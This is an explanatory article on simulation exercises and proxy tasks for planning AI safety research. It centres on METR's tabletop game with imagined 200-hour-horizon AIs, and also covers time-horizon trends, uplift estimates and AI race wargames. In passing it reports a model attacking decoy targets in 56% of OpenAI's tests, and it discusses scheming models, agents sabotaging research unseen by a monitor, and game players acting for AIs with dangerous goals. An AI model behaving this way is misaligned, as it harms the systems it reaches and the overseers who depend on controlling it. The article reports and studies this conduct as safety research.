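# Simulation exercises and proxy tasks for planning AI safety research

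## Why rehearse for AI capabilities that do not exist yet?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because someone misuses them or because they act against their developers' intentions. Much of it concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so researchers work with substitutes. In a simulation exercise, people act as if the future system already existed. In a proxy task, a current model or a safe task stands in for the real one. Armed forces used similar methods long before AI researchers, and much of the evidence on how well rehearsal works comes from them.

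### The basic terms

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator has said stronger safeguards or different work become necessary. For example, a company might decide that a model that can break into well-defended computers on its own needs tighter security than earlier models.

In a simulation exercise, people act within an invented situation to learn about a real one. For example, a hospital might send volunteers with painted wounds through its emergency ward. If the participants only talk and write, with no real equipment or forces, it is a tabletop exercise. Thomas Kwa ran one at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Three researchers spent two hours pretending to have much stronger AI than they had. A wargame is a simulation exercise about conflict in which the human players' decisions change what happens next. For example, when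 two teams contest an imaginary strait, a side that loses a convoy on the first turn may be short of fuel on the third. A gamemaster, called an umpire in military games, decides the result of each move. Many wargames are also tabletop exercises, since the players move counters rather than ships.

A proxy task is one that researchers can run now in place of a task that is dangerous or needs a system that does not exist yet. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a simulated hacking test with decoy targets, which the company used to find out whether its models would attack outside computers when the test became too hard for them.

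Plans of this kind often use the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, introduced the measure by timing human experts on a set of tasks and then running AI models on the same tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, had a horizon of around 50 minutes, so it could complete about half of the tasks that take skilled people that long.

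Uplift is how much more people get done, or how much faster they do it, with AI than without it or with an earlier AI. The commentator Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites a METR estimate from late 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, by a factor of about 1.9. An uplift figure is hard to interpret without its baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and help with AI research against how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024.

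### Exploring, training and measuring

People run exercises to explore what might happen, to train the participants, or to measure or forecast something. An exercise can do one of these well and the others badly.

Suppose a laboratory spends an afternoon pretending that thieves have copied its newest model, and the staff discover that nobody on the night shift has the authority to shut down the servers. The exercise has succeeded as exploration, and a single run was enough to prove that the gap exists. It does not show that the staff would now handle a real theft better. To find that out, the laboratory would have to compare how people with and without the practice handle a later incident. The exercise also does not show how likely a theft is or how many hours a real one would take, because the organisers decided that a theft would occur and set its timeline.

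An exercise can serve one purpose and fail at another. A team that repeats a drill until everyone knows the script may get faster but discover nothing. A forecasting exercise may produce an accurate probability without making the forecasters any better at responding to the event. The purposes can also conflict, because the organiser of an exploratory exercise often deliberately picks an unlikely and awkward case, which makes the exercise useless as a forecast. Proxy tasks are used mainly for measurement, where the concern is construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

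### How much time is there?

Kwa's players imagined AIs with a 50% time horizon of about 200 hours, while the best real models in February 2026 had one of about 12 hours. The gap is log₂(200/12), or about 4.1 doublings. How long it would take to close depends on which trend continues. METR (2026) estimates a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023, and 196 days (which it rounds to seven months) for the whole series since 2019.

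| Doubling time | Nearest METR trend | Time from 12 to 200 hours | Date, counting from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | since 2024 | about 12 months | February 2027 |
| 4 months | since 2023 | about 16 months | June 2027 |
| 7 months | since 2019 | about 28 months | June 2028 |

The unrounded doubling times of 131 and 196 days give about 17.5 and 26 months. Kwa expected such AIs in 12 to 18 months. All of these dates are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which alone gives a range of about 14 months to more than 21. Its test suite contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just 5 of them and estimated the rest. If the true starting point was 6 hours rather than 12, every date in the table would be one doubling time later.

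Even so, the range is informative when compared with the time that preparation takes. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) treat the point at which AI agents can do strong research and engineering on their own as a natural deadline for safety measures, and write that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. A team that began a two-year programme when 12-hour AIs appeared would finish about four months before 200-hour AIs arrived on the slowest trend in the table, eight months after on the middle one and a year after on the fastest. To finish by the time 200-hour AIs arrived, the team would have to begin when the best models managed tasks of about 19 hours on the slowest trend, 3 hours on the middle one and 40 minutes on the fastest.

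The two-year figure is a judgement from a paper that grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and some preparation clearly goes faster. OpenAI's two cybersecurity thresholds, defined in April 2025, are a real case of planning ahead. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. OpenAI had not yet specified the Critical-level safeguards, and it committed to halting further development at that level until it had.

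In February 2026 OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. About seven months later, on 1 September, it announced that another model, Astra, was Critical. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections, and released the model on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). A second Critical rating followed on 5 November, for a specialised hacking model that OpenAI gave to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports.

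Those weeks of work added to safeguards that OpenAI says it had improved with every launch since February, and they still caused a delay, so they don't prove that a determined company can prepare in weeks. OpenAI had started earlier for biology. It says that in June 2025, as its models approached the High level in that field, it was already strengthening safeguards and expanding its testing. Anthropic also accepted a delay to prepare, moving the training of its next flagship model from November to January 2027 to protect the model better against theft and improve its means of overseeing it, according to a Russian-language news item, The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*.

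Such delays may become a formal requirement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared standards that would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold.

The thresholds can change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its whole framework. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) says the company had changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Zvi accepts Anthropic's judgement that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, remains below the second biology threshold, but rejects its similar judgement about AI research. A team that prepares for the exact wording of one threshold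 may find that the wording has changed by the time the team is ready.

### Does early work pay?

A short lead time does not show that work done now is worth much. Some researchers think most of it has little value, because today's models are far less capable than the ones that cause concern, so findings about them may not carry over. They also expect later models to do the research better and faster than people can.

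The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the second reason carefully in 2025. He compares two routes to a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability. On the "humans-only path", people solve the whole problem themselves. On the other, they first build an "alignment MVP" (from "minimum viable product"), an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. Carlsmith argues that an alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so if people could succeed alone, they could also succeed this way, and probably sooner. The idea that AI could do research has become less speculative since he wrote. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported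 in September that OpenAI's agents were taking on complex tasks and accelerating experiments across its research teams.

Carlsmith does not conclude that people should wait. He thinks automation could fail in several ways because people did not prepare for it. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work for an AI to learn from and few experts to grade its attempts. AIs do best at tasks that people have put a lot of tedious, task-specific work into, and perhaps nobody will have done that work for alignment research. A laboratory with an alignment MVP may still give it too little time, computing power or staff.

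He also worries about evaluation. Experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, and while people often have grounds to believe that a human colleague is honestly trying, such grounds are harder to find for an AI. He expects research that experiments can check to be easier to automate than conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about it. If he is right, early human effort is better directed at developing ways to judge research than at routine experiments, although he expects automated experimenters to help with that too.

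Ryan Greenblatt's *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* (2025) challenges the other reason for waiting, that today's models differ too much from future ones. He calls this argument "mostly right" but describes two situations in which weak models would still matter.

The strongest models that developers can trust not to be scheming, that is, secretly working against them, may remain close to the level of 2025. Developers would need such a model to supervise stronger, less trustworthy ones. They would also need it as the baseline for experiments in which researchers train a flaw into a model and check whether their methods detect it, since these experiments are worthless if the baseline model already has the flaw. Greenblatt considers this scenario possible but unlikely, and predicts that the best trusted models will be much more capable. OpenAI's decoy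 test partly fits his prediction. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went for the decoys in 56% of the tests, while the more capable Astra never did, though a clean record on one test is far from enough to be confident that a model is not scheming.

His second situation seems the stronger of the two. Once AIs do the work of researchers, labour becomes plentiful and computing power scarce, so it makes sense to shrink experiments. Greenblatt imagines an experiment that takes 1 million forward passes (single runs of a model) and only 1,000 passes of an AI researcher's effort to set up. If the AI researcher instead spends 10,000 passes on setup, it might find an equally valuable version that works on a model needing 100 times less computing power. The experiment then uses the equivalent of 10,000 passes, and the total falls from 1,001,000 to 20,000, about a fiftyfold saving. He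 grants that real trade-offs will be messier and that small experiments will not recover all the value of large ones. But if the reasoning holds even roughly, automated researchers will do much of their work on small models, and test beds that people build for such models now will remain in use.

"Current" in his title means May 2025, when a leading model such as OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about two hours by METR's later estimate, a sixth of the figure for February 2026. Each further doubling of the time horizon makes it less plausible that trust will stop at the May 2025 level. The argument from cost does not weaken in the same way, because it never required the small models to be near the frontier.

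Some preparation hardly depends on which models turn out to matter. By 2021 alignment researchers were already discussing what to do before "crunch time", the last few months or years in which, on some views, most of the important work will happen. If those views are right, they are a reason to equip whoever will be working then, though people usually raised the prospect to play down the direct value of present research. Suggestions included learning the relevant fields in advance, getting used to picking up new AI tools quickly, and spending a week or a month each year working without regard to cost, to find out what that requires. Someone proposed fire drills, in which a team would spend a day or a week working as though a rival laboratory had just announced a decisive breakthrough. One worry was that without an agreed way to declare the emergency, people would waste much of it arguing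 over whether it had begun.

These ideas came from brainstorming and had not been tried. Habits, like findings, can also become outdated if people practise for the wrong future. But the ideas take little time to test. Kwa's exercise took a few people two hours, whereas a year of research on a model that will soon be obsolete has to teach a great deal to be worth the time.

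## What happens when researchers pretend to have much stronger AI?

Kwa published his account of METR's exercise in March 2026. He expected that by late 2027 companies might release models so often that METR could not keep up without extensive help from AI, and he wanted to learn how to work with that help before then. METR ran the exercise to find out which ways of working would emerge, what would hold people up, and how much faster they would work. The first two questions are exploratory, but the third calls for measurement, and a two-hour game with three players is poorly suited to measuring speedup.

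### How the game worked

One manager and two researchers played themselves, with the priorities they had at the time. In the scenario, METR had AIs with a 200-hour time horizon, while everyone else had the technology of February 2026. The players were therefore still evaluating 2026 models and emailing people who didn't have the stronger AIs. They had coding agents (programs that let a model write and run code on its own) and basic project-management methods suited to the stronger AIs. The AIs worked twice as fast as the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's newest model in February, and METR could afford to run them. Given the relevant context, they wrote as well as an entry-level METR employee.

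The players spent 15 minutes choosing goals, 35 minutes on each of two imagined days, and 35 minutes discussing the result. Each day had two 15-minute turns, followed by five minutes of observations. In each turn, the players met for five minutes about everyone's plans, then spent ten minutes acting out half a day's work, for a total of 40 minutes of action over the two days. The afternoon turn also covered the night.

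During a turn, everyone filled in a shared spreadsheet at once, recording hour by hour what they and their agents did. The agents' work existed only as entries in the sheet. Nate Rush, for example, spent the first day prompting an imaginary Claude to improve METR's infrastructure for collecting data from people. On the second day, he was busy just understanding what his colleagues' agents had built.

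Kwa, as gamemaster, watched the sheet, asked players to explain their actions and ruled on whether the AI would have succeeded. He knew roughly how many hours METR staff had needed for similar work, and he made a mental estimate for each action. In an earlier version he scored each task for messiness and rolled for success, but this was too slow for three players with 16 or more actions each, and the scores were subjective. In the final version the players made a quick intuitive judgement and checked it with him.

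### The odds behind the rulings

Under the exercise's rules, the AI had a 50% chance of success on a clean task that would take a skilled person 200 hours, and an 80% chance on one that would take 40. "Clean" meant about as tidy and checkable as the average task in HCAST, one of METR's test suites. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of ways such tasks are easier than real work: a program can score them automatically, they involve no other agents, and they rarely require anyone to economise on a limited resource.

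METR finds the time horizons of real models by fitting a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks towards failure on long ones. The same can be done with the game's two numbers, as an illustration that Kwa did not himself give. Let the chance of success on a task of t hours be

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/200)^k)

At 200 hours, this equals one half for any k. To get 80% at 40 hours, (1/5)^k must equal 1/4, so k = ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86.

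The fivefold gap between the two horizons is an assumption, and some real models have had a much wider gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, about an elevenfold gap. The estimates are noisy, but a 200-hour AI with the same gap would reach 80% only on tasks of about 19 hours. The last column of the table shows its odds.

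| Task | Chance of success, 80% at 40 hours (the game) | Chance of success, 80% at 19 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 94% | 87% |
| 40 hours | 80% | 72% |
| 100 hours | 64% | 60% |
| 200 hours | 50% | 50% |
| Five independent 40-hour tasks, all successful | 33% | 19% |

The bottom row matters most for planning. If a project consists of five week-long tasks and nobody checks them, the project succeeds only a third of the time, even under the game's more generous assumption. One 200-hour task succeeds more often than all five together, which makes sense only if the AI catches some of its own mistakes or if its failures cluster in tasks it cannot do at all. If someone inspects each task and has the AI repeat the failures, the five tasks take 6.25 attempts on average. The extra attempts use few resources, but a person has to inspect a week's worth of work each time to find out whether a task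 failed.

### How much faster?

Most players thought they had worked three to five times as fast as they would have with real February 2026 models, getting through one to two weeks of work in two days. Kwa warned against putting much weight on this estimate, because the players could have been optimistic about how much they would get done and the figure would vary a lot between teams.

He did use it for a rough formula, which assumes that speed grows as some power a of the time horizon. The imagined AIs had about 17 times the horizon of the real ones, so a threefold speedup means 17^a = 3, which gives a = ln 3 / ln 17, or 0.39. The players' upper figure of a fivefold speedup gives 0.57. Each time the horizon doubles, a team gets 31% faster with the lower exponent and 48% faster with the higher one.

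The factor of 17 is also uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6, the model behind the 12-hour baseline, runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). If the true figure was 5 hours, the imagined AIs had 40 times the horizon, and a threefold speedup implies an exponent of 0.30. If it was 66 hours, they had only three times the horizon, and the exponent is close to 1. One guess at one horizon also can't show that a power law is the right kind of formula.

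It is also unclear what the players were multiplying. In a note published in May, METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift. The first is the time AI saves on the tasks people did before they had it, the second is the time it saves on the tasks they choose once they have it, and the third is the gain in the value of their work. Under simplifying assumptions, the third lies between the other two. In METR's more extreme example, an engineer divides her time between documents, which AI does not speed up, and pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), which it makes five times faster. Her uplift is 1.67 on her old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on her new tasks. These figures differ because she now writes many pull requests that were not worth the trouble before.

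The game's players chose their work knowing what their AIs could do, so an estimate of "one to two weeks of work" probably resembles the highest of these measures. A threefold speedup by that measure could be worth much less than three times as much research.

The 349 technical workers METR (2026) surveyed between February and April expected much smaller gains than the players did. The median respondent said AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. That forecast implies a 25% gain in one year, whereas the players imagined a three- to fivefold gain over 12 to 18 months. Some of the difference must come from the scenario, since few respondents can have been picturing 200-hour AIs. Respondents were also estimating value, and when METR asked about speed, the median answer for the present was 3 times.

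Both numbers are estimates, not measurements. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average. METR's staff, who knew that result, reported the lowest gains in value of any group in the survey.

### Where the imagined time went

The qualitative results seem more useful, and Kwa thought so too. He had already run two single-player test games, and some themes came up in all three games.

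Researchers today may think about an idea for days before anyone builds it, because building it takes so much work. In the game, an agent produced a first version within a couple of hours, and players did most of their thinking afterwards. They spent their time understanding results when a task was well within the agents' ability, and checking the work when it was close to the limit. Agents could do perhaps 200 human hours of work overnight, but only on tasks that suited them, such as improving a well-defined score. To use that time, researchers would have to arrange their projects so that such a task was ready every evening.

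Choosing between ideas and organising the work also became harder. If agents can carry out ideas almost as fast as a person can describe them, there is little reason to try only the best one. A researcher might try the top three at once and then struggle to keep track of them.

Some independent evidence supports trying more ideas. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, and learned that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Having an AI try the ideas could save much of that time, if it can tell a success from a failure. When METR had six models work on the same contest, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but careful checking showed that their gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements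 of about 1% and 1.5%.

The largest predicted delay came from steps that agents cannot speed up. Kwa described research as nested loops, in which agents write and revise code within minutes, a researcher runs short experiments over hours, and training runs, data collection from human testers and reviews by colleagues take days or weeks. Once the innermost loop is nearly instant, the outer ones determine how long a project takes.

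He illustrated this with an imagined project, a paper on whether AI agents could use a shared scratchpad to sabotage research while a monitor watched them. A researcher first spends two days thinking and writing a design. An agent then builds the evaluation in three hours, a job that would have taken more than two weeks in 2024. METR's leadership takes two days to approve the project. A laboratory then takes ten days to arrange access to an unreleased model, while METR tests public models, fine-tunes some of them and pays contractors to check the results. Testing the unreleased model, reading its attempts and writing the report take six more days. Review takes the remaining 22 days, with five at METR, fourteen at the laboratory and three more at METR.

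The total is 42 days. Agents work for about eight hours of that, not counting the time to run the evaluations. Kwa compares these eight hours with 1,000 hours of everything else, a ratio of well over 100 to 1, but he counts all 24 hours of each day. With eight-hour days, the ratio is still about 40 to 1.

The example is hard to reconcile with the estimate of a three- to fivefold speedup. Cutting two weeks of programming to three hours shortens an eight-week project to about six weeks, making it only 1.3 times as fast. Making the agents instantaneous would then save less than 1% of the remaining time. Large gains would have to come from running several projects in parallel. Kwa expects researchers to do this, with agents briefing them on each project, until switching between projects becomes too burdensome. He thinks they would then put their spare effort into improving each project slightly.

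The scenario also partly explains the delays outside METR. The exercise held the rest of the world at February 2026, which isolated the effect of better AI on METR's own work but ruled out any improvement at the laboratories whose access and reviews METR waits for. A laboratory with its own 200-hour AIs might finish its review in days. It might also send METR several times as many models to evaluate, which was the worry that prompted the exercise.

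Tom Cunningham, one of the players, quickly ran into the same bottlenecks. He spent his imagined days writing down what he wanted and giving feedback on drafts, and was soon waiting for new runs and other people's comments. He suggested using agents, which could often predict what he was waiting for. Each draft report could come with an agent's best guess at particular colleagues' comments, the results of a survey or benchmark that hadn't been run yet, and the public reaction, with the reasons a click away. He would deal with everything predictable before sending the draft to real people, whose answers would be more useful because he could not have guessed them. Kwa describes a related habit of starting long experiments before knowing whether the project needs them.

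One reader of Cunningham's suggestion doubted that AIs would be good at such predictions and thought the predictions amounted to basic sanity checks. Kwa replied that an agent with access to everything a colleague had written, and to each new piece of her feedback, might anticipate at least half of what she would say. This is a guess, but METR could easily test it on old drafts and the comments they received. Even a very good predictor would not shorten the longest delays in the imagined project, the fourteen days of review and the ten days of waiting for access, because METR needs the laboratory's actual agreement and model.

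Cunningham compared his role to that of a professor running a laboratory or a partner in a consulting firm, who reviews other people's work and waits for the next draft. He warned that such professors often lack time to follow detailed arguments, so their students have less reason to check them and the laboratory may produce superficial papers. He worried less about agents, because with them verification always takes little effort. He also thought that junior staff would struggle to contribute because they know less about the field.

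### Who decided that the AI had succeeded?

Readers most directly challenged the assumption that the AI's work would take little effort to verify. For less verifiable tasks, the rules gave no odds, and the gamemaster decided how well the AI had done. One researcher objected that this could change the conclusions. He had been giving Claude Opus only high-level directions for his experiments, and when he looked into the details, he often found very poor decisions that the final output didn't show. By the time he was satisfied with an experiment, much of the uplift was gone. He doubted that asking the AI for a summary or a proof of its own correctness would solve this, and he expected more complex tasks to take more effort to check.

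Kwa partly answered this objection when another reader asked how the game worked. He based his rulings on how long similar work had taken METR staff, and he assumed that a clean 200-hour task would either succeed half the time or contain about one big mistake on average. This is reasonable for clean tasks, but the objection was about messy ones, where the rulings still depend on his and the players' intuition.

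Failures are also easier to detect in the game than in real work. When a gamemaster announces that the agent has failed, the player knows at once, but in real work she may spend an afternoon finding out, or never find out. The game could lead players to predict that they would spend their days checking, but it could not show them how long checking takes, because a spreadsheet entry has no details to inspect. This probably biased the speed estimate upwards. It does not weaken the prediction that human review would become a bottleneck, since well-hidden errors would make that bottleneck worse.

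Imagined AIs may also be more capable than real ones with the same measured horizon. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data published by OpenAI and Google, that AI completes far shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, METR could have an AI with a measured 200-hour horizon and still be some way from the game's conditions. The scenario did allow for a difference by making the AIs "staggeringly good" at verifiable tasks and only "decent" at messy ones, but it left Kwa to decide how large the difference was.

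### What has happened since

Kwa expected such AIs in 2027, so his predictions cannot be fully checked yet. Several can already be compared with what happened as software companies adopted weaker agents.

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that engineers should use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. Colleagues normally review a pull request before the company merges it, so the records show both how much people produced and how closely others reviewed it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

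The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise had causes other than AI. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to developers whose use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two alternative methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, although He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

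Human reviewers did not keep up with the growth in pull requests. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

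This is good evidence for the prediction that human review becomes scarce. But Kwa's players expected to spend their days checking, whereas the company mostly had people check less. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, though that measure misses hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. Checking less would be riskier for an organisation like METR, because an unnoticed error in an evaluation can make a dangerous model look safe.

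The speedup also came slowly. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and doubled after roughly nine months of use. The game left out this learning period, because players received suitable tools along with the AIs and judged their speed after two imagined days. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The company had generous budgets and was very enthusiastic about AI, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

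These figures allow a rough test of Kwa's exponent. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from about 50 minutes to about 12 hours, a factor of 14. With an exponent of 0.39, people should have become about 2.8 times as fast, but all three measured gains were smaller. The software company's gain was 2.09x before correcting for other causes and 1.46x after, and the workers in METR's survey reported going from 1.3x to 2x, a gain of about 1.5x. Pull requests are a crude proxy for research, and many of these people were not using the best available model, so the comparison is too rough to establish the exponent. It does suggest that 3x is an optimistic figure for 200-hour AIs.

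Public code gives weaker evidence on review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations and found lower rates of human review where the signs of automation were strongest. In the typical period, pull requests with traces of AI were 8.1 percentage points less likely than others to have been reviewed by a human. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made jointly by a human and an AI are closed without explicit review, and that contributions from developers with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members.

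Anthropic's own research gives more mixed evidence about the bottlenecks. In a later analysis, Kwa considered the company's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every result needs a fixed amount of coding and of other work, then even instantaneous coding could only double their output of both code and results. An eightfold rise per person would mean that the other work does not limit them so strictly. They might be writing more code for each result, or AI might have sped up the other half of their work too. Kwa presents the modelling as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

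METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from inside. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its earlier pace, based on growth since October 2025 on Anthropic's version of a benchmark index. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate depends heavily on method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and 1.4 if the comparison includes models from other companies.

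In informal polls, Anthropic staff with access to the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because individual gains do not add up to an equal acceleration of the company, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as in the earlier period METR used for comparison. The two figures have different baselines, since Anthropic already used AI in that earlier period. Still, the gap between them is a reason not to read the players' 3-5x as a forecast for METR as a whole.

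METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next twelve months. This is in some tension with the idea that slow experiments and reviews absorb nearly all the gains from stronger AI, but METR has little confidence in the finding, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The two organisations' work also differs, since Anthropic can often judge a new model by its scores, while METR has to interpret its results, defend them and clear them with the companies concerned.

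People close to the work sometimes underestimate how much AI will speed it up. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Repeating the game with different players would help separate the effects of the scenario from those of the players. Kwa hoped to hold it every month with a different team, and suggested a version with 50-hour AIs to guide METR's plans for the following quarter. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June lists the original exercise but mentions no repeat. If horizons double every four months, a 12-hour AI in February leads to a 50-hour one in October, so the 50-hour version may already have little left to rehearse. METR could instead compare the game's predictions with how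 its own work changes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies track how researchers divide their time and how often AI errors slip past reviewers. The same records at METR would show whether its staff spend their days checking, as predicted.

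## What do role-played AI races and crises show?

METR's game kept the world outside METR as it was in February 2026. Three other exercises instead simulate how companies and governments compete, bargain and sometimes fight over AI.

### Three exercises

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop wargame about a race to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. Usually 8 to 12 people play in four teams. Two teams represent the US and Chinese governments, and two represent technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent.

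Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two "policy actions" of any kind and divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", a chart showing which advances unlock others. The tree has four levels, with transformative AI at the top. All teams commit at once, and they can keep their choices secret. The facilitator decides what happens, using judgement, dice and each team's scores for budget and for soft, hard and cyber power. A team wins by safely developing transformative AI or by holding a large enough lead in one of those scores. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if a team deploys transformative AI without sufficient safety measures.

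The research organisation RAND runs a more tightly scripted series called "Day After AGI" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). For two hours, 10 to 16 people play members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a security crisis, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, then a second instalment that the organisers wrote beforehand. They don't develop any AI. Nobody rules on outcomes, so this is a tabletop exercise rather than a wargame. Notetakers record what the players needed to know, which capabilities they lacked and which plans they wished someone had written. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four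 runs of one scenario, "Robot Insurgency".

The AI Futures Project is the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. According to its *About Us* page, the group has run its own four-hour exercise more than 30 times, with 8 to 14 players at a time. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The game opens in April 2027, when a US company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. In some versions, one player acts for the AIs and draws their goals from a set that includes both harmless and dangerous ones. A gamemaster rules on the results, often in a hurry. According to the project's brief summary of outcomes, most games end with superintelligence, cyberattacks always occur, Taiwan is sometimes a battlefield and a few games reach a world war.

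### Did the players or the rules produce the results?

Companies in Intelligence Rising spend a good deal of time persuading governments that AI safety matters, but they put most of their own research capacity into making AI more capable. They either ignore safety until the very end or try to get governments to pay for it.

The rules explain part of this. A company that spends capacity on safety has less left for winning, but its safety work benefits every team because unsafe AI makes everyone lose, so we would expect some free-riding. But the rules did not require companies to promote safety in public and neglect it in private, and many of the players already knew and cared about AI risk. If real companies face similar incentives, good intentions may not be enough to resist them.

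No team delayed deploying transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. This may be largely because the game was about to end. A team that waits on the last turn gives up its chance to win and has no later turn in which its caution could help. Some players did pause development before the highest level of AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this frequently led to better outcomes.

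Races in the game are also dangerous partly because, when several teams reach transformative AI together, each rolls dice separately for safety, and a single failure ruins the ending for everyone. If each team had an 80% chance of being safe (an illustrative number, not one from the game), two teams would both be safe 64% of the time, and three would all be safe only 51% of the time. This rule may be realistic, but playing the game 43 times cannot confirm that it is.

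Other recurring results also mix rules and choices.

| Result in Intelligence Rising | What the rules contribute | What the players contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and theft of AI secrets are widespread | Teams have cyber power scores and can act in secret | They choose whom to rob, and allies sometimes pool their defences |
| Governments react late and stability falls | Governments get two actions per two years, and new AI products create problems unless someone acts early | Government teams worry about misinformation while companies automate jobs on a large scale |
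| US elections upset agreements | Dice decide an election every second turn | They decide how the new president behaves |
| China nationalises its companies more easily | The facilitator makes US nationalisation pass extra checks, such as opposition in Congress | The Chinese government and company teams plan together without instructions to do so |
| Parties break treaties to slow AI | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will comply | Usually at least one decides to cheat |
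| The runner-up attacks the leader | A team that deploys safe transformative AI can win outright | They choose the means, which in a few games included nuclear weapons |

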